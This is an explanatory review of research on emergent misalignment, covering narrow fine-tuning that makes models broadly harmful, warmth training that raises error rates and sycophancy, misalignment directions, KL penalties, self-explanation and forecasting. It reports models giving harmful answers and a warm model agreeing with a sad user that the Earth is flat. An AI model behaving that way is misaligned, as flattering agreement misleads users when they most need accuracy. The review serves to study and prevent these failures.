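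A quick repair to a misaligned model may not last. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect depended on the length of the answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could make the models misaligned, then well-behaved, then misaligned again.

Good behaviour learned in pretraining may not protect a model from the effects of later fine-tuning on harmful advice. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. All four became misaligned, including the one pretrained on examples of well-behaved AI.

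### Warmth and accuracy

Training for a quality people want can have side effects too. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral Small and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to sound warmer.

Researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations to be more empathetic and informal, while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They checked a sample of 50 rewrites by hand. The training data was meant to teach a style and no new facts.

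The researchers then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%. Warmth training raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points in medicine, the largest increase.

They also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions. In one example, a user says they have been feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The warm model sympathises and agrees that the Earth is flat.

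| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from several statistical analyses, so small differences between rows mean little. But the larger effects show that the problem is worse when someone is sad or mistaken, which is when they may most need an accurate answer.

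The researchers tested several other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, but the increase in errors was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

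As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and the test. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the decline. However, the two styles may have differed in more than warmth, and directness itself may help a model correct a user.

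Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models associate warmth with agreement because people often soften or avoid unwelcome truths to be kind. When they instructed models to be warm, without training them, accuracy also tended to fall, but less consistently. This suggests that the models had already learned this association. They don't claim that every way of making a model warm would reduce its accuracy. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as answers from skilled therapists.

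### Confining training to the narrow behaviour

Soligo and colleagues studied why a model trained on bad medical advice becomes harmful in general, when it could learn only to give such advice. They built a model that had learned only this narrow behaviour and compared it with one that had become broadly misaligned.

Researchers had GPT-4o write questions on subjects such as medicine, each with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers made models broadly misaligned. The researchers subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones, which gave a direction representing misalignment. Adding this direction to an ordinary model's activations produced harmful answers, and removing it from a misaligned model reversed much of the misalignment. Directions from models trained on different datasets had a cosine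 similarity above 0.8, and one direction could correct models trained on several datasets. Developers can also use such directions during training to prevent broad misalignment.

Mixing the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects did not keep the lesson narrow. Adding a KL penalty did. A loss of this kind has the general form

L = L_narrow + λ × average KL(p₀ ‖ p)

L_narrow is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the medical examples. The average covers prompts on other subjects, p₀ is the original model's distribution of answers to a prompt, and p is the new model's. The penalty applies only to prompts on other subjects, so it doesn't directly limit the change in medical answers. The penalty used in reinforcement learning usually does limit the intended change, because it applies to the prompts on which the model is being rewarded.

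Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to a question about money 1% of the time, and medical training would raise this to 20%. If we group the answers into harmful and harmless ones, the divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.20) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.80) = 0.18 nats

The penalty pushes the model back towards its original rate of 1%.

Soligo and colleagues could then compare the narrow solution with the general one that ordinary training finds. They used three measures:

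- **Efficiency.** They measured how far each solution lowered the loss on the training examples for a given size of change to the parameters. The general solution lowered it further.
- **Stability.** They disturbed each solution slightly and measured how much the training loss rose. It rose less for the general solution.
- **Significance.** They measured how much a change of a given size altered the model's predictions on pretraining text. The general solution altered them more.

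The first result may explain why training favours general misalignment. Training lowers the loss in small steps, so it is likely to find a solution that achieves a low loss with a small change to the model. The third result suggests that general misalignment uses a distinction that was already useful for predicting ordinary text. A model trained on many stories about villains may need only a small change to write like one, but predicting text has rarely required it to represent an assistant that is harmful only when discussing medicine.

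The researchers say that these measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they haven't tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalise. They also ran no pretraining experiments, so the link to pretraining is a hypothesis.

Simpler precautions may help. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. A lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment. Betley and colleagues were less optimistic about stopping early, because their models kept improving at the task after misalignment had begun. Developers can also use inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model to make the mistakes that appear in the examples. The mistakes then seem obedient rather than malicious, much as when a user asks for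 insecure code.

A KL penalty protects only the behaviour that its prompts cover. A developer training for warmth might include hundreds of factual questions and still miss the problem if none came from a sad user with a false belief. The penalty also preserves the original model's faults.

### When good behaviour spreads

The same tendency can be useful. In one small experiment, researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on about 6,000 good answers to questions about medical ethics. GPT-4o wrote the answers using four established principles of bioethics. The researchers then asked the model 50 questions about environmental policy, such as whether to enforce fishing quotas that cost communities their livelihoods. GPT-4o scored the model's answers from 0 to 100.

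| Quality judged | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 77.6 | 82.4 |
| Coherence | 81.8 | 84.9 |

Training on ethics answers failed in an earlier attempt with about 600 examples but led to an improvement in a larger experiment. That improvement may not be mainly moral, because the trained model also answered the questions more directly. In a separate test, fine-tuning the model on its own answers to ordinary questions also raised its alignment and coherence scores. GPT-4o both wrote the ethics answers and judged the results, so it may have given higher scores to a model that had adopted its style. A useful control would be to train another copy on equally clear answers about a subject with no ethical content, such as plumbing.

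Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a more surprising case of training on one criterion improving other behaviour. They trained models to explain what influences their own answers. In one task, Qwen3-8B was given a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A" and had to predict how its answer would change without the hint. The researchers could check the prediction by removing the hint and asking again.

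Their loss has the same form as the one above. The first term is cross-entropy on explanations of the original model's behaviour, and the second is a KL penalty that keeps the model's answers close to the original's. The model's behaviour still changed a little during training, which made some of the training explanations out of date. Despite being trained on these outdated explanations, the model usually described its new behaviour. When its old and new behaviour differed, its explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on the hint task, 82% on a task about judging people's conduct and 63% on one about refusing requests.

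Without the KL penalty, the models' explanations matched the original behaviour better than the models' current behaviour. The penalty probably helped because it kept most of the training explanations true. In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of training explanations that matched the model's current behaviour. The model's explanations followed its current behaviour when at least about 70% of the training explanations matched, but became much less accurate at 60%.

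The skill also extended to new behaviour. The researchers trained the model to answer nonsense questions about invented subjects, but not to explain its answers. It correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint 90.5% of the time, and 79.8% of the time on nonsense questions it had never seen. A model without the nonsense training predicted these answers no better than chance.

In another test, they combined explanation training with warm responses like those in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. The model's behaviour on questions with hints changed, and its explanations changed to match. Self-explanation could therefore give developers an easy way to detect some side effects. But each model learned to answer only one kind of question about itself, so one that can report whether a hint changed its answer might not report that training on music had made its medical advice worse.

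### Predicting the spread before training

Experts' intuition has so far been a poor guide to whether training on one criterion changes other behaviour. Soligo and colleagues report that experts surveyed about such experiments before emergent misalignment became public failed to predict the result. A filter for harmful content would also have missed Woodruff's dataset, which contained nothing obviously harmful.

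Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations as it read each test question, before any narrow fine-tuning. They could use these activations to predict how well aligned the model's answer to that question would be after fine-tuning. A developer could use this method to identify which questions to worry about, though not necessarily which datasets are dangerous. Zhang and colleagues also tried 29 learning schedules on one model and dataset. None improved general behaviour without raising training loss, so a developer probably can't rely on the schedule alone to prevent misalignment from spreading beyond the training task.

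*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) aims to predict specific failures from the training data, the model and the setting where people will use it. Its formula combines signals from the data with two base rates: how often weaker models showed the failure after training on other datasets, and how often the target model showed it before training. In a mixture of harmless and harmful examples, these signals helped find problems that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter missed. When the researchers used the signals to edit real post-training data, models often scored higher on multiple-choice alignment tests, but it was unclear whether their behaviour improved.

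A demanding test of any forecasting method would use pairs of datasets that look similar but have different effects. Existing pairs include insecure code that the user did or did not request, popular and unpopular tastes, and warm and cold versions of the same answers. The method would have to predict which dataset in each pair would cause more trouble, and what kind, in a model that wasn't used to develop it. For the warm answers, it should predict more factual errors but no fall in refusals. It would also have to predict correctly for new pairs, since its designers could adjust it to fit the known ones.

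Soligo and colleagues' measures could be part of such a method. Before full training, a developer could make a small narrow change and a small general change to the model, and compare how efficiently each lowers the loss on the new data. If the general change is much more efficient, the developer could add a KL penalty or rewrite the examples. However, it is hard to know which general change to test. Researchers found the direction for misalignment only after models had become misaligned, and there may be other side effects that nobody has thought to measure.
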